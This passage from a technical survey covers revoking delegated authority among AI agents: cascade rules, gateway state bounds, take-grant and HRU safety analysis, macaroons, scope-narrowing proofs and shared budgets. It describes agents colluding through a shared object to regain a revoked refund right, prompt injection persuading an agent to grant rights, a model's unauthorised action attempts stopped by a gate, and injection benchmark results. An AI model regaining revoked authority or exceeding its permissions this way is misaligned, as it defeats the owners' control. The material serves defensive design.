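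Liu and colleagues then withdrew 1,960 grants one at a time and compared the results of the different rules. The tree cascade gave the correct answer in 35.7 per cent of cases and the domain-limited cascade in 49.0 per cent. The tree cascade cut off an agent that still had another grantor in all 320 cases where there was one. The domain-limited cascade left some authority in place in all 880 cases where authority should have disappeared in another organisation. VERA was correct in all 1,960 cases, but the standard of correctness was the edge target, which is VERA's own definition, so this result shows only that the code computes that definition. The software also rejected all 500 revocations with an unauthorised signature and all 260 proofs that omitted a grant.

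The 20 repetitions test whether the software is stable but add nothing to the variety of workflows. Averaged over the 25 combinations, the tree cascade removes too much for 46.9 per cent of grants, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 29.3 to 64.8. Liu and colleagues chose these workflows themselves, so the 28 LangGraph applications they collected from other developers' public code better indicate how often agents share workers. Of the 47 graphs they extracted, 31 had an agent or step with more than one parent. However, Liu and colleagues could test revocation on only 18 of the graphs, because the other 29 contained loops, which VERA's model excludes unless they are unrolled into successive steps.

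The guarantee also covers only the revocations a service has seen so far, which are the beginning of a growing log. The service can check that a target is correct for those revocations. If the notice about B's grant has not arrived, the service will correctly calculate from the entries it has that C keeps its authority, and C will go on issuing refunds. VERA detects when a log has lost entries the service already saw, but leaves delivery delay to another mechanism. It also assumes that organisations do not sign contradictory evidence.

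### Policies that require several approvals

The edge target is wrong for a shop that allows C to issue refunds only if A and B both approve. Under this conjunctive authority, A's revocation should stop C and D at once. Liu and colleagues state that policies requiring all grantors, or some minimum number of them, need different targets.

A more general definition covers both cases. It assigns each agent a number k, the number of approvals it needs. The root starts out active, and each other agent becomes active once at least k active principals have granted it the permission. The target is every agent that was active before the revocation and is not active after it. With k = 1 for every agent, this is the edge target. With k = 2 for C and k = 1 for the others, revoking A's grant to C puts C and D in the target. The tree cascade removes the same two agents, so it is correct here, although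 it removed too much under the disjunctive policy.

The gateway must store k, the number of valid grants an agent needs, separately from the grants. If it only checks that all of C's current grants are valid, C will still pass after A's grant is deleted, because B's is valid. When several grants are revoked together and every grant is necessary, combining the lists of agents that each revocation would stop on its own finds every agent that loses authority. If C needs only two of three grants, this method can miss it, because revoking any one grant leaves C active but revoking two stops it.

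Real systems mix the two policies. In System R, a user who received a privilege on one table from several grantors needed only one of those grants to keep it. But a user who defined a view (a virtual table computed from others) over several tables received only the privileges they held on every one of those tables. Similarly, a refund agent might need permission both to read the order and to make the payment, but only one grantor for each permission.

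### Why current permissions are not enough

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a gateway discards information it will need later if it saves storage by keeping only a list of who may currently issue refunds. Suppose that in one shop the manager authorises A, and A authorises C. In a second shop the manager has made the same arrangement but has also authorised C directly. Both shops have the same list, because A and C may issue refunds in each. Even a complete record of who can reach whom through chains of grants would be the same, because in both shops the manager reaches A and C, and A reaches C. But if the manager revokes A's permission, C must stop issuing refunds in the first shop and may continue in the second.

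Choi and colleagues compare histories of grants, revocations and uses. An exact gateway can store the same state for two histories only if each possible continuation is valid after both or after neither. Histories that meet this condition form a group, and the gateway needs a different state for each group. The question is how many groups can have the same reachability.

Their proof arranges the root v₀ and N other principals v₁ to v_N in a chain, each granting the permission to the next. The chain alone lets every principal reach all later ones. Now add any selection of shortcuts, which are grants that skip at least one principal, such as v₀ to v₂. They do not change who can reach whom. The root and the N others form N(N+1)/2 forward pairs, and N of these are links of the chain, so the number of possible shortcuts is

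N(N+1)/2 − N = N(N−1)/2.

Suppose every grant into v_j is revoked except for one possible shortcut, and v_j then tries to use the permission. All the grantors still have the authority to revoke because the chain up to v_j's predecessor is intact. The attempt succeeds only if the shortcut exists. Any two different selections of shortcuts differ in at least one shortcut, so some test of this kind gives different results for them. There are 2^(N(N−1)/2) selections, so the gateway needs at least N(N−1)/2 bits to distinguish them.

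For ten agents below the root, this is 45 bits, enough to distinguish about 35 trillion situations with identical current permissions and reachability. A list of currently authorised agents takes only ten bits, while the whole graph takes 100, one for each possible grant. Even for many permissions, none of this is much memory, so storing the grants themselves is the practical choice. Limiting every agent to one grantor reduces the requirement to on the order of N log N bits and makes the tree cascade exact, but C could then no longer work for both A and B.

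The result assumes that the gateway must decide correctly in every possible future. Choi and colleagues also consider a system that stores too little to do so. Suppose each of the 45 shortcuts is present with probability one half, and someone later asks about one of them at random. They show that a system that has kept half of the information will be wrong at least 11 per cent of the time, however much it computes afterwards, unless it can consult the original records again. The amount the gateway must store also depends on the revocation policy. Under Griffiths and Wade's rule, even the full graph is insufficient, because whether D keeps its authority depends on whether C's grant to D came before or after B's grant to C, so the gateway must store timestamps too.

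Some developers might let the language model track grants in its notes. Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, two models whose trained parameters are public. Each test used a pair of histories that required opposite answers to the same final request, and a model scored only if it answered both correctly. The model received the events in eight batches and rewrote its notes after each one, in at most 1,024 tokens, before seeing the final revocation and request. An exact record of the grants would always have fit within that limit.

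Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly using its own notes, and Gemma answered 61. Given an exact record instead, they answered 94 and 88 correctly, so most of the errors arose in keeping the notes or in using them. Choi and colleagues ran the notes through an ordinary program and found both problems. Many of Qwen's notes were readable but failed at least one of four test revocations. For permissions that expire, Gemma's notes passed these tests in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma itself answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. In cases with cascades, Gemma sometimes kept a grant in its notes after removing the one it depended on.

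GPT-5.6, a stronger model from OpenAI, answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly when it saw the full history. With an automatic summary of 256 tokens, it answered none correctly. The summaries were identical for the two histories in each pair, so no model could have done better from them. Models better than Qwen and Gemma might keep better notes, and all the histories were synthetic, so the error rates may not apply to other agents. But an ordinary database can store the grants exactly, using few resources, so there is little reason to rely on a model for this.

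In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues placed a gate with a trusted record of grants between Qwen and the actions it proposed. Qwen made eight unauthorised attempts in 128 episodes without the gate, and all eight took effect. It made another eight in 128 other episodes with the gate, and none took effect. The gate did not improve Qwen's judgement, as Qwen answered no pairs correctly in either condition.

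## Choosing an access-control model in which safety can be decided

A gateway with an exact record of grants can determine who may issue refunds now. The manager may also want to know who could obtain that permission after any sequence of further grants. No algorithm can answer this for every system if the rules by which agents may change permissions are very general, but with more restrictive rules, a program can answer it about as fast as it can read the delegation graph.

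### The access matrix and the safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalizes the question using the access matrix, the table of principals and resources introduced earlier. A state of the model consists of a set of subjects (active principals), a set of objects that includes the subjects, and a matrix P, where P[s, o] is the set of rights subject s has to object o.

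Commands change the matrix. Each command tests for certain rights in certain cells and, if all are present, carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can enter a right into a cell, delete one, or create or destroy a subject or an object. In the shop, a delegation command might enter *refund* into P[y, gateway] if *refund* is in P[x, gateway] and *delegate* is in P[x, y]. Commands have no loops and cannot test for the absence of a right.

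A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell of the access matrix that does not already contain it. A state is safe for a right if no sequence of commands starting from that state leaks the right. Since some leaks are intended, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before the analysis. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, object that a right could still reach an untrusted subject through a trusted one. They keep trusted subjects in the matrix but assume that those subjects initiate no changes.

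The exact definition of safety matters for revocation. Suppose C loses the refund permission and later regains it. This is a leak, because C lacked the permission just before regaining it. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, prefer a definition they call simple safety, under which a system is unsafe only if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. C's recovery of the permission does not count under simple safety if C held the permission at the start. An analysis that uses simple safety to check that a revocation lasts should therefore start from the state just after the revocation.

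### Why no algorithm decides safety for every system

Harrison and colleagues prove that safety is undecidable by building a Turing machine out of subjects and rights. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Its program determines what to write, which state to enter and whether to move left or right, based on the current state and the symbol being read. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a chosen final state.

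The access matrix represents the machine as follows:

- Each tape cell that the machine has visited is a subject, and each subject has the right *own* to the next one, which puts the cells in order.
- If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right named X to itself.
- If the machine is in state q, the subject for the cell it is reading has a right named q to itself.
- The last subject has a right named *end* to itself.

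Suppose the program says that a machine in state q reading X should write Y, enter state p and move left. The corresponding command takes two subjects, s and s′. It tests that s owns s′ and that P[s′, s′] contains q and X. It then deletes q and X from that cell, enters Y in their place and enters p into P[s, s]. If the tape contains W, X, Y, Z and the machine is reading the second cell, the rights change like this:

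| Subject | Rights to itself before | Rights to itself after |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | W, p |
| s₂ | X, q | Y |
| s₃ | Y | Y |
| s₄ | Z, end | Z, end |

A similar command handles moves to the right. If the machine moves past the last subject, another command creates a new subject with the blank symbol and transfers *end* to it. The matrix always contains exactly one right representing a machine state, so at most one command applies at a time, and the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right named after the final state leaks exactly when the machine enters that state. (Tripunitara and Li point out that a machine that starts in its final state needs a separate check, because nothing leaks in that case.) An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

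Writing a separate algorithm for each system would not always work either. Harrison and colleagues note that one fixed set of commands can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program. No algorithm can decide safety for every starting state of a system with those commands.

Safety can be hard to decide even in real systems, which have finite memory. Without commands that create subjects or objects, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. A platform that lets agents create workers without limit and developers write their own rules for granting rights could have everything the encoding requires.

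### A decidable case, and proofs for particular systems

Harrison and colleagues also found a restriction that makes safety decidable. In a mono-operational system, each command performs only one operation, so no command can both create a subject and give anyone rights to it. New subjects are then interchangeable, and an analyst needs to consider at most one. With g kinds of right, |S| initial subjects and |O| initial objects, the shortest sequence that leads to a leak has at most

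g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands. If the shop had one kind of right, five subjects and the gateway as a sixth object, the bound would be 43.

For a fixed set of commands, safety can be decided in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. If the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed leak can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. A single command can make the problem this hard. If its conditions test whether k subjects all have rights to one another, finding a leak means finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph, which is an NP-complete problem.

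Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original proof, which several textbooks had repeated. The proof left out commands that delete rights, but these matter because a subject that loses a right and then regains it has caused a leak. Their corrected proof gives somewhat longer bounds but confirms that the problem is in NP. The original argument is correct for simple safety.

Mono-operational systems are too limited for most purposes, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledge. An orchestrator could create a worker, but the same command could not also record that the worker belonged to the orchestrator, and no later command could tell that worker from any other new one.

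Even when safety is undecidable for a class of systems, it may be provable for a particular system in that class. Harrison and colleagues compare this with programming-language grammars, where people can prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous even though no algorithm can decide this for every grammar. Tripunitara and Li describe a system that is not mono-operational, in which only one command can grant the right *read*, and only if someone already has it. Nobody has it at the start, so by induction nobody ever will.

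Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control, where users decide who may use their resources. Their algorithm decides safety for a well-known scheme of this kind, the Graham-Denning scheme, in time cubic in the size of the input. In this scheme, an object's owner can grant rights to it, and another holder can pass on a right only if its copy carries a special flag. For example, C could have a flagged refund right and give D an unflagged one, which D could use but not delegate. The scheme also has rules that Harrison and colleagues' commands cannot express naturally, such as transferring everything a subject owns when someone removes that subject. A model can therefore be expressive enough for practical use and still have an efficient safety test.

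### The take-grant model

The take-grant model replaces the designer's commands with four fixed rules. Its state is a graph in which the label on an edge from x to y lists x's rights to y. Two rights, t (take) and g (grant), control how other rights move:

- Take: if x has t to y, x can copy any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has g to y, x can give y a copy of any right that x has.
- Create: x can create a new vertex and have any rights to it.
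- Remove: x can give up its own rights to any vertex.

Only subjects can apply the rules. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, studied graphs made up entirely of subjects. In such a graph, a subject p can obtain a right r to q exactly when some subject s already has r to q and a path of edges labelled t or g, whatever their direction, connects p to s (Snyder 1980, *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*). A program can search for such a path in time proportional to the number of vertices and edges.

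To test the shop, give each of the five delegation arrows the label g and give all five principals the right *refund* to the gateway. The manager then revokes A's refund right. The remove rule only lets subjects give up their own rights, so the analyst represents this by deleting A's edge to the gateway and then runs the test. A still has g to C, and C still has *refund*, so the answer is that A can regain it. The g edge points from A to C, so C cannot simply grant the right to A, but they can use a new object, N:

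1. A creates N and has t and g to it.
2. A grants C the right g to N.
3. C grants N the right *refund* to the gateway.
4. A takes *refund* from N.

N works like a folder that both agents can use. To stop this, the manager must also remove the g edges that connect A to the user and to C.

Even that may not be enough if the agents share other storage. Suppose A can write to a notes store, M, and C can read from it, so A has g to M and C has t to M. Snyder's general condition groups subjects into islands, where t and g edges connect the subjects directly. Rights can move between islands over a bridge, which is a path through objects whose edge labels follow one of a few patterns. The path from A through M to C is a bridge, so A can put the right g to N into M, C can take it from there, and they can continue from step 3. There would be no bridge if both agents could only read M or both could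 only write to it. Further conditions apply if the recipient or the current holder is an object. Checking the general condition also takes linear time.

The test assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder therefore defines theft, in which p obtains a right although none of the right's original holders grants it to anyone. For a subject such as A, theft is possible exactly when A can obtain the right t to one of those holders. Nobody in the shop has t to the user or to any agent, so A cannot steal the refund right and must persuade a holder to grant it. An attacker may be able to persuade C by prompt injection, so the manager should not rely on C's refusal. Snyder also shows how to compute the smallest number of subjects who must act. In the example with M, two must act, A and C, so an attacker would have to control or deceive both.

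The simplicity that makes the test fast also limits what the model can express. An agent with g to another can pass on every right it has, so if C can delegate refunds to D, it can also delegate its access to the customer database. Rights have no expiry dates or conditions, and the model does not record which grant each right came from. Later, a Purdue doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, extended the model to look for security flaws in an existing computer system, and the designers of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, based an access-control model on it.

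### Trust management and "speaks for"

The shop and D's company do not share an access matrix. Each signs statements about whom it trusts, and the gateway has to work out what follows from them. In 1993, Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin published a calculus for this kind of reasoning. Its central rule is:

if A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s.

If D speaks for C, C speaks for A, and A speaks for the user, then the gateway can treat D's request as the user's. When all the statements have this form, we can decide whether one principal speaks for another by searching for a path between them. An unrestricted "speaks for" passes on all of a principal's authority, so the calculus also has roles, which let a principal delegate only the authority it has in a particular role. The calculus can also represent "C for A", a principal distinct from both C and A, so that an access-control list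 can treat C's delegated requests differently from A's own.

Such a calculus determines whether the current statements justify a request. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005) analyzed what may become true as other parties add or remove statements. In the languages they studied, each principal defines roles, which are named sets of principals. A statement can add to a role a single principal, the members of another role, the members two roles share, or the members of a linked role, such as "the workers of every approved partner". The analyst specifies which roles may gain statements and which may lose them.

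Li and Tripunitara describe the general form of such an analysis. It takes a starting state, the rules for changing it, a set of trusted subjects who initiate no changes, and a condition that must hold in every reachable state. In the original safety question, the condition is that a particular subject does not have a particular right.

These role languages have no negation, so adding a statement never removes anyone from a role. Answering most queries therefore requires examining only one state, either the largest, which contains every statement that anyone may add, or the smallest, which lacks every statement that anyone may remove.

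| Query | Question for the shop | State to examine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple safety | Could an outsider ever issue refunds? | Largest | Polynomial |
| Availability | Will D always be able to issue refunds? | Smallest | Polynomial |
| Bounded safety | Will only A, B, C and D ever issue refunds? | Largest | Polynomial |
| Liveness | Could the shop ever have nobody to issue refunds? | Smallest | Polynomial |
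| Mutual exclusion | Could anyone ever both issue and audit refunds? | Largest | Polynomial |
| Containment | Will every refund agent always be a vetted agent? | No single state | Depends on the language |

Suppose the shop's refund role includes all the workers of D's company, and that company may add workers. In the largest state, it has added an outsider, who can then issue refunds. Checking the smallest and largest states is not enough to decide containment, which here means that every refund agent is vetted. The smallest state may have no refund agents, and the largest may have only vetted ones, but in some state between them D's company has added a worker whom nobody has vetted.

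Containment takes polynomial time if roles can include only individual principals and whole roles. Allowing intersections as well makes it coNP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check but may be hard to find. Allowing linked roles instead of intersections makes it PSPACE-complete. A designer who needs to answer containment queries therefore has a reason to leave out both features, even though each makes policies easier to write.

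### What a 2026 agent framework can decide

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a preprint from Huawei, proposes a framework that adds agents to an organisation's existing access rules. It uses relationship-based access control, which derives permissions from a graph of relationships. An agent may use a resource only if a chain of delegations links the agent back to a human who has the permission, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource. The framework runs on OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation engine, and distinguishes six types of delegation.

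| Type | What it allows | How the framework handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Acting for the delegator without constraints ("speaks for") | A delegation edge without a condition |
| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or resources | The agent's session must be in the resource's scope |
| Conditional | Acting only while a condition holds, such as a region | The engine evaluates the condition at each request |
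| Temporal | Acting only within a time limit | The same, with a condition on the time |
| Depth-bounded | Passing authority on at most K times | A separate relation for each level, for a small fixed K |
| Group | Acting after several principals approve | A trusted check before the edge enters the graph |

The language has limited support for group delegation because it has no general way to count approvals. The check happens before an edge enters the graph, so withdrawing approval later does not automatically remove the edge. If C needs approval from both A and B, and A withdraws, some other component must notice and delete the edge to C.

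For each request, the engine decides whether the current graph and context give the agent the permission. Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the engine allows a request, a human with the permission, a valid chain of delegations and a suitable session all exist. So if a revocation leaves no such combination, the engine refuses the request. In tests on synthetic graphs with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took under seven milliseconds, although adding agents more than doubled the mean time in the largest cases.

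These results do not settle the safety question, because they concern a given graph and context. Whether an outsider could ever issue refunds depends on which relationships people and agents may add later. The component that writes relationships to the graph accepts them from identity tokens and other trusted sources, and the proofs do not limit what it may add. If a designer set such limits, the largest-state method should work here too. The analyst would keep human permissions fixed, assume that every condition on a delegation holds, add every delegation, session and scope relationship that the limits allow, and check the outsider's access once. If the outsider were denied access in that state, they would be denied it in every reachable state, because the rules for agents combine these relationships only by union and intersection. If human permissions could change, the method might fail,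 because OpenFGA also supports exclusions, which can cause an added relationship to remove a permission.

The proof also does not establish that a delegate receives only the permissions the delegator meant to pass on. In the framework's core schema, a delegation edge does not record which permission it passes on. Suppose Alice can read and edit a folder, and she delegates to an agent intending it only to read the folder. If the agent has a session in the folder's scope, it is also allowed to edit the folder unless a condition on the edge prevents this. All three parts of the soundness theorem would still hold, because Alice is allowed to edit the folder, the chain is valid and the session is in scope.

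## Proving that delegation never widens authority

Alice's agent could edit her folder because the delegation did not record that she meant to allow only reading. Some tokens avoid this problem by carrying their own restrictions. Any holder can add a restriction, but nobody further down the chain can remove it.

### Adding restrictions to a macaroon

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token that contains a list of restrictions, called caveats. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short value. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the value, and nobody can feasibly recover the key from the value.

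Suppose the gateway keeps a secret key K and gives C a macaroon for issuing refunds. C then delegates to D, and D to E, a worker at a third company:

1. The gateway picks a random identifier n, computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n) and sends n and s₀ to C.
2. C wants to limit D to 200 dollars per refund. It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 200") and sends D the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
3. D wants E to handle a single order. It computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order = 7114") and sends E the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₁.
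4. When E requests a refund, the gateway starts from K and n and recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂ in turn. If the result matches the value E presented, the list is genuine, and the gateway checks the request against both restrictions.

To drop the restriction to one order, E would have to present the shorter list with s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂. To change 200 to 500, E would need s₀. D knows s₁, so it can still issue refunds for other orders, but this is within D's own authority. D and E together can do no more than D could alone.

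Adding "amount ≤ 900" would not help E either, because a request must satisfy every restriction on the list. Adding a restriction c to a macaroon m can therefore only narrow perm(m), the requests it allows:

perm(m′) = perm(m) ∩ {r : r satisfies c} ⊆ perm(m).

This holds only if the gateway refuses any request that carries a restriction it does not recognize. If it skipped such restrictions, a misspelt limit would have no effect. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, a restriction passes only if it is among the conditions the service has found true of the request, so an unknown one fails.

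*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) proves that removing restrictions from a macaroon is infeasible. In the proof, an attacker may request macaroons and extensions of its choice and look at any of them. It wins if it produces a valid macaroon that is neither one it has seen nor an extension of one, so removing a restriction counts as a win. If nobody can feasibly distinguish HMAC's outputs from random values, the attacker's chance of winning is negligible. The proof assumes that the attacker sees each macaroon before any extension of it. Someone who steals D's macaroon and later steals C's violates that assumption. This does not imply that an attack exists, but the theorem does not rule one out.

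A restriction can also require evidence from another service. Suppose C wants the shop's fraud checker to approve D's refunds. C creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the restriction, one that only the fraud checker can read and one that the gateway can decrypt using s₀. If the fraud checker approves, it uses the key to start a second macaroon, which D presents with the first. The gateway can check the second macaroon without any prior arrangement with the fraud checker.

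### Biscuit and token exchange

Only a service that has K can check a macaroon. If D's token also had to work at ten other companies, each would need K, and anyone who stole K from one of them could create tokens with any authority. This was one reason for developing Biscuit, a token based on public keys, according to Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021). The issuer signs the token with a private key, and any service can check it with the matching public key, which cannot be used to create new tokens.

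The first block of a Biscuit contains the holder's rights, and later blocks contain checks that reduce them. According to the library's documentation, Docs.rs' *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, changing or removing a block makes the signature check fail. In a design proposal from the project, reproduced by RustRepo, each block's signature covers the next block's public key, and the token includes the last private key. When D adds a block for E, it signs the block with the private key it received and gives E a new one. E would need the old private key to remove D's block.

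The service must therefore check that the presenter has the last private key. Otherwise, E could delete the final block and present the rest. López-Alt proved a similar signature chain secure, although not Biscuit's exact format. In López-Alt's chain, the presenter signs with the last private key, which prevents this truncation.

OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) instead routes each delegation through a central server. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) explains that the standard's nested "act" fields record who is acting for whom, and a "may_act" field restricts who may do so. D's token could record that D acts for C, C for A, and A for the user. But a correct record of the chain does not limit what D can do. The server can issue a narrower token at each step, as South recommends, but the standard does not define how much narrower it must be. If the server dropped C's 200-dollar limit, the recorded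 chain would still be accurate. A proof that authority narrows would have to include the server's rules.

### The induction along a chain

Muruaga defines a scope as four sets, S = (R, T, L, X). They contain the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the pairs of action types that must not occur in one session. Combining two scopes keeps only the permissions they share and all the prohibitions of both:

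S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, T₁ ∩ T₂, L₁ ∩ L₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When pᵢ₋₁ delegates to pᵢ, software outside the model computes S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ), where S_role(pᵢ) is the scope of the recipient's role. Suppose C may read orders and issue refunds but may not both read the customer list and send external email in one session. If C delegates to D, whose role allows issuing refunds and deleting records, D may only issue refunds, and C's prohibition also applies to D.

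A scope S′ is no wider than S if R′ ⊆ R, T′ ⊆ T, L′ ⊆ L and X′ ⊇ X. Induction on n shows that S(pₙ) is no wider than S(p₀) for every n. For n = 0 the two scopes are identical. Suppose the claim holds for n − 1. The resources in S(pₙ) are the intersection of those in S(pₙ₋₁) with another set, so they are a subset of those in S(pₙ₋₁) and therefore of those in S(p₀). The same argument applies to T and L. The prohibitions in S(pₙ) include all those in S(pₙ₋₁), which include all those in S(p₀). The claim therefore holds for n.

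The last step relies on transitivity, meaning that if S″ is no wider than S′, and S′ is no wider than S, then S″ is no wider than S. This is true of subsets but not of every rule for comparing limits. Suppose a gateway accepts a child's limit if it exceeds the parent's by no more than one dollar, to allow for rounding in currency conversion. A limit of 500 dollars could then grow to 600 over 100 delegations, even though every comparison succeeds. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a rule to prevent this, under which transitivity must either follow from the definition of the comparison or be established by checking every case in a finite set. Otherwise, the gateway must refuse any chain longer than one delegation.

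In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) defines an agent's authority as Muruaga does, by intersecting permissions along the chain, but argues for the resulting guarantees informally and leaves formal proofs to later work.

### The two theorems in Bounded Agents

Muruaga's first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, adds a budget for potential damage. Each resource has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. Each agent p has a ceiling, max(p), and a running total of what it has used, used(p). The resources that p can still reach are

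BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ max(p) − used(p)}.

Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. An agent with a ceiling of 0.8 that has already used 0.3 can therefore access the document but not the record.

The theorem states that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁) at each delegation. It assumes that scopes narrow, that every agent uses the same scores, that the child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and that the child's used total is no lower. The child then has no more budget left than the parent, so the parent can reach every resource the child can. Software can easily violate the last assumption by copying the parent's total to the child only at delegation. If the parent then uses more of its budget, the child may be able to reach resources that the parent no longer can. The software must therefore raise the child's total whenever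 the parent's rises.

The second theorem, Composition Soundness, concerns harm that requires more than one action, such as reading confidential data and then emailing it to an outsider. It assumes that every prohibited outcome requires both action types in at least one pair in X, that X does not change during the session, and that the gateway admits one action at a time. Then no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. If one did, it would contain both actions of a pair in X, but the gateway would have refused the second because the first was already in the session's history. Admitting one action at a time is necessary because a gateway that checked two workers' actions simultaneously could approve both before either entered the history.

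The theorem depends most on the assumption that X is complete, which requires a person to foresee every harmful combination. A user's declared intent can also lift a prohibition before the session starts, and the theorem then covers only the remaining pairs. Muruaga, an independent researcher, proved both theorems by hand, and no proof assistant has checked them.

### What the evaluation measured

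Only 99 of the 3,154 test cases in Muruaga's evaluation cover chains of delegation. These chains had two to eight steps, and the software gave the expected answer for all of them, refusing 76 and allowing 23. Most of the other cases test whether the rules prevent harmful actions within a session.

InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) are collections of attacks on agents that use tools. For these, Muruaga checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool call, without running a model. In AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether the model could resist manipulation.

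| Test | Harmful action | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB | Stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, by domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

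The rules worked best against attacks that need a forbidden combination of actions. The direct harm that remained in InjecAgent came from single actions the agent was permitted to take. In AgentDojo, 18 of the 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four succeeded because Muruaga's list of prohibitions omitted reading followed by deleting. In InjecAgent, removing a single pair of actions from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9 per cent.

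The rules also stopped some legitimate work. Muruaga tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The model's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In the banking tasks, which most resemble the shop's refunds, the rate fell from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent without approval and 58.8 per cent with it. All the tasks are synthetic, and Muruaga wrote the prohibitions for each set of tests, so both the protection and the drop in completed tasks may differ elsewhere.

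### When several children share one budget

Suppose the manager gives C a total refund budget, of which 400 dollars remain. C delegates to three workers and gives each a ceiling of 400 dollars. Every chain passes the narrowing check because no worker has a higher ceiling than C, but together the three workers can refund 1,200 dollars.

*Bounded Agents* does not rule this out. Each child inherits its parent's used total as a minimum, but Muruaga defines no account that siblings share. If one worker spends 400 dollars, the definitions do not raise the other two workers' totals. The theorem still holds because it compares each agent only with the agents above it. An implementation could keep one total for the whole session, but the theorem does not require this.

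Preventing the overspending requires a condition on the sum. For each capability v, let budget(v) be the amount allocated to it and spent(v) the amount its holder spends directly. The condition is

spent(v) + Σ budget(c) ≤ budget(v),

where the sum covers all the direct children c of v. It follows that v and everything below it can never spend more than budget(v) in total. This is immediate for a capability without children. For any other, assume that the claim holds for each child. The children and everything below them then spend at most Σ budget(c), so the condition keeps the total within budget(v). The argument needs each capability to have one parent. C can satisfy this by holding two separate capabilities, one from A and one from B.

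Schrock's Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and may never become a standard, specifies software that enforces this condition. A database records how much of each capability's budget its holder has consumed or reserved. To create a child, the software first reserves the child's amount from the parent's balance. It then marks the amount as consumed, records which child it funds, and registers the child with that budget. If C tries to give three workers 150 dollars each, the first grant leaves 250 dollars, the second leaves 100, and the third fails. If the software crashes after marking an amount as consumed but before registering the child, the amount stays consumed until someone resolves the discrepancy.

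If the shop divides the budget in advance, one worker may run out while another has money it does not need. The shop could instead charge each refund to both the worker's account and C's. Each of the three workers could then have a ceiling of 400 dollars, but together they could spend only 400, first come, first served.

Either method requires a single atomic store, a database that completes each change entirely or not at all and prevents conflicting changes from interleaving. Otherwise two servers could both read C's balance of 400 dollars before either updated it, and both could approve a 400-dollar grant. The draft requires every component that can spend, delegate or revoke any part of a budget to use the same store. Exchanging spending records later can reveal an overspend but cannot prevent it. Organisations that cannot share a store must either claim only a separate limit for each component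 that spends or restrict the capability to one of those components. The shop's single gateway meets the requirement. If D could also issue refunds through a second payment service with its own database, each service might pay out the full budget.

Offline delegation therefore works for a limit on each refund but not for a limit on a shared budget. D can add "amount ≤ 200" to a macaroon without contacting anyone, because whether a refund meets that limit does not depend on what other workers do. Checking whether 400 dollars are still available requires the shared store, because other workers draw on the same budget. Schrock describes a signed capability without that store as "replayable budget metadata".

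A child's money has already left the parent's account, so the draft must also specify whether revoking the parent stops the child. Each capability contains a signed choice between two modes. In direct mode, a child registered before the revocation keeps its budget, while in cascade mode every descendant loses the right to start new spending.

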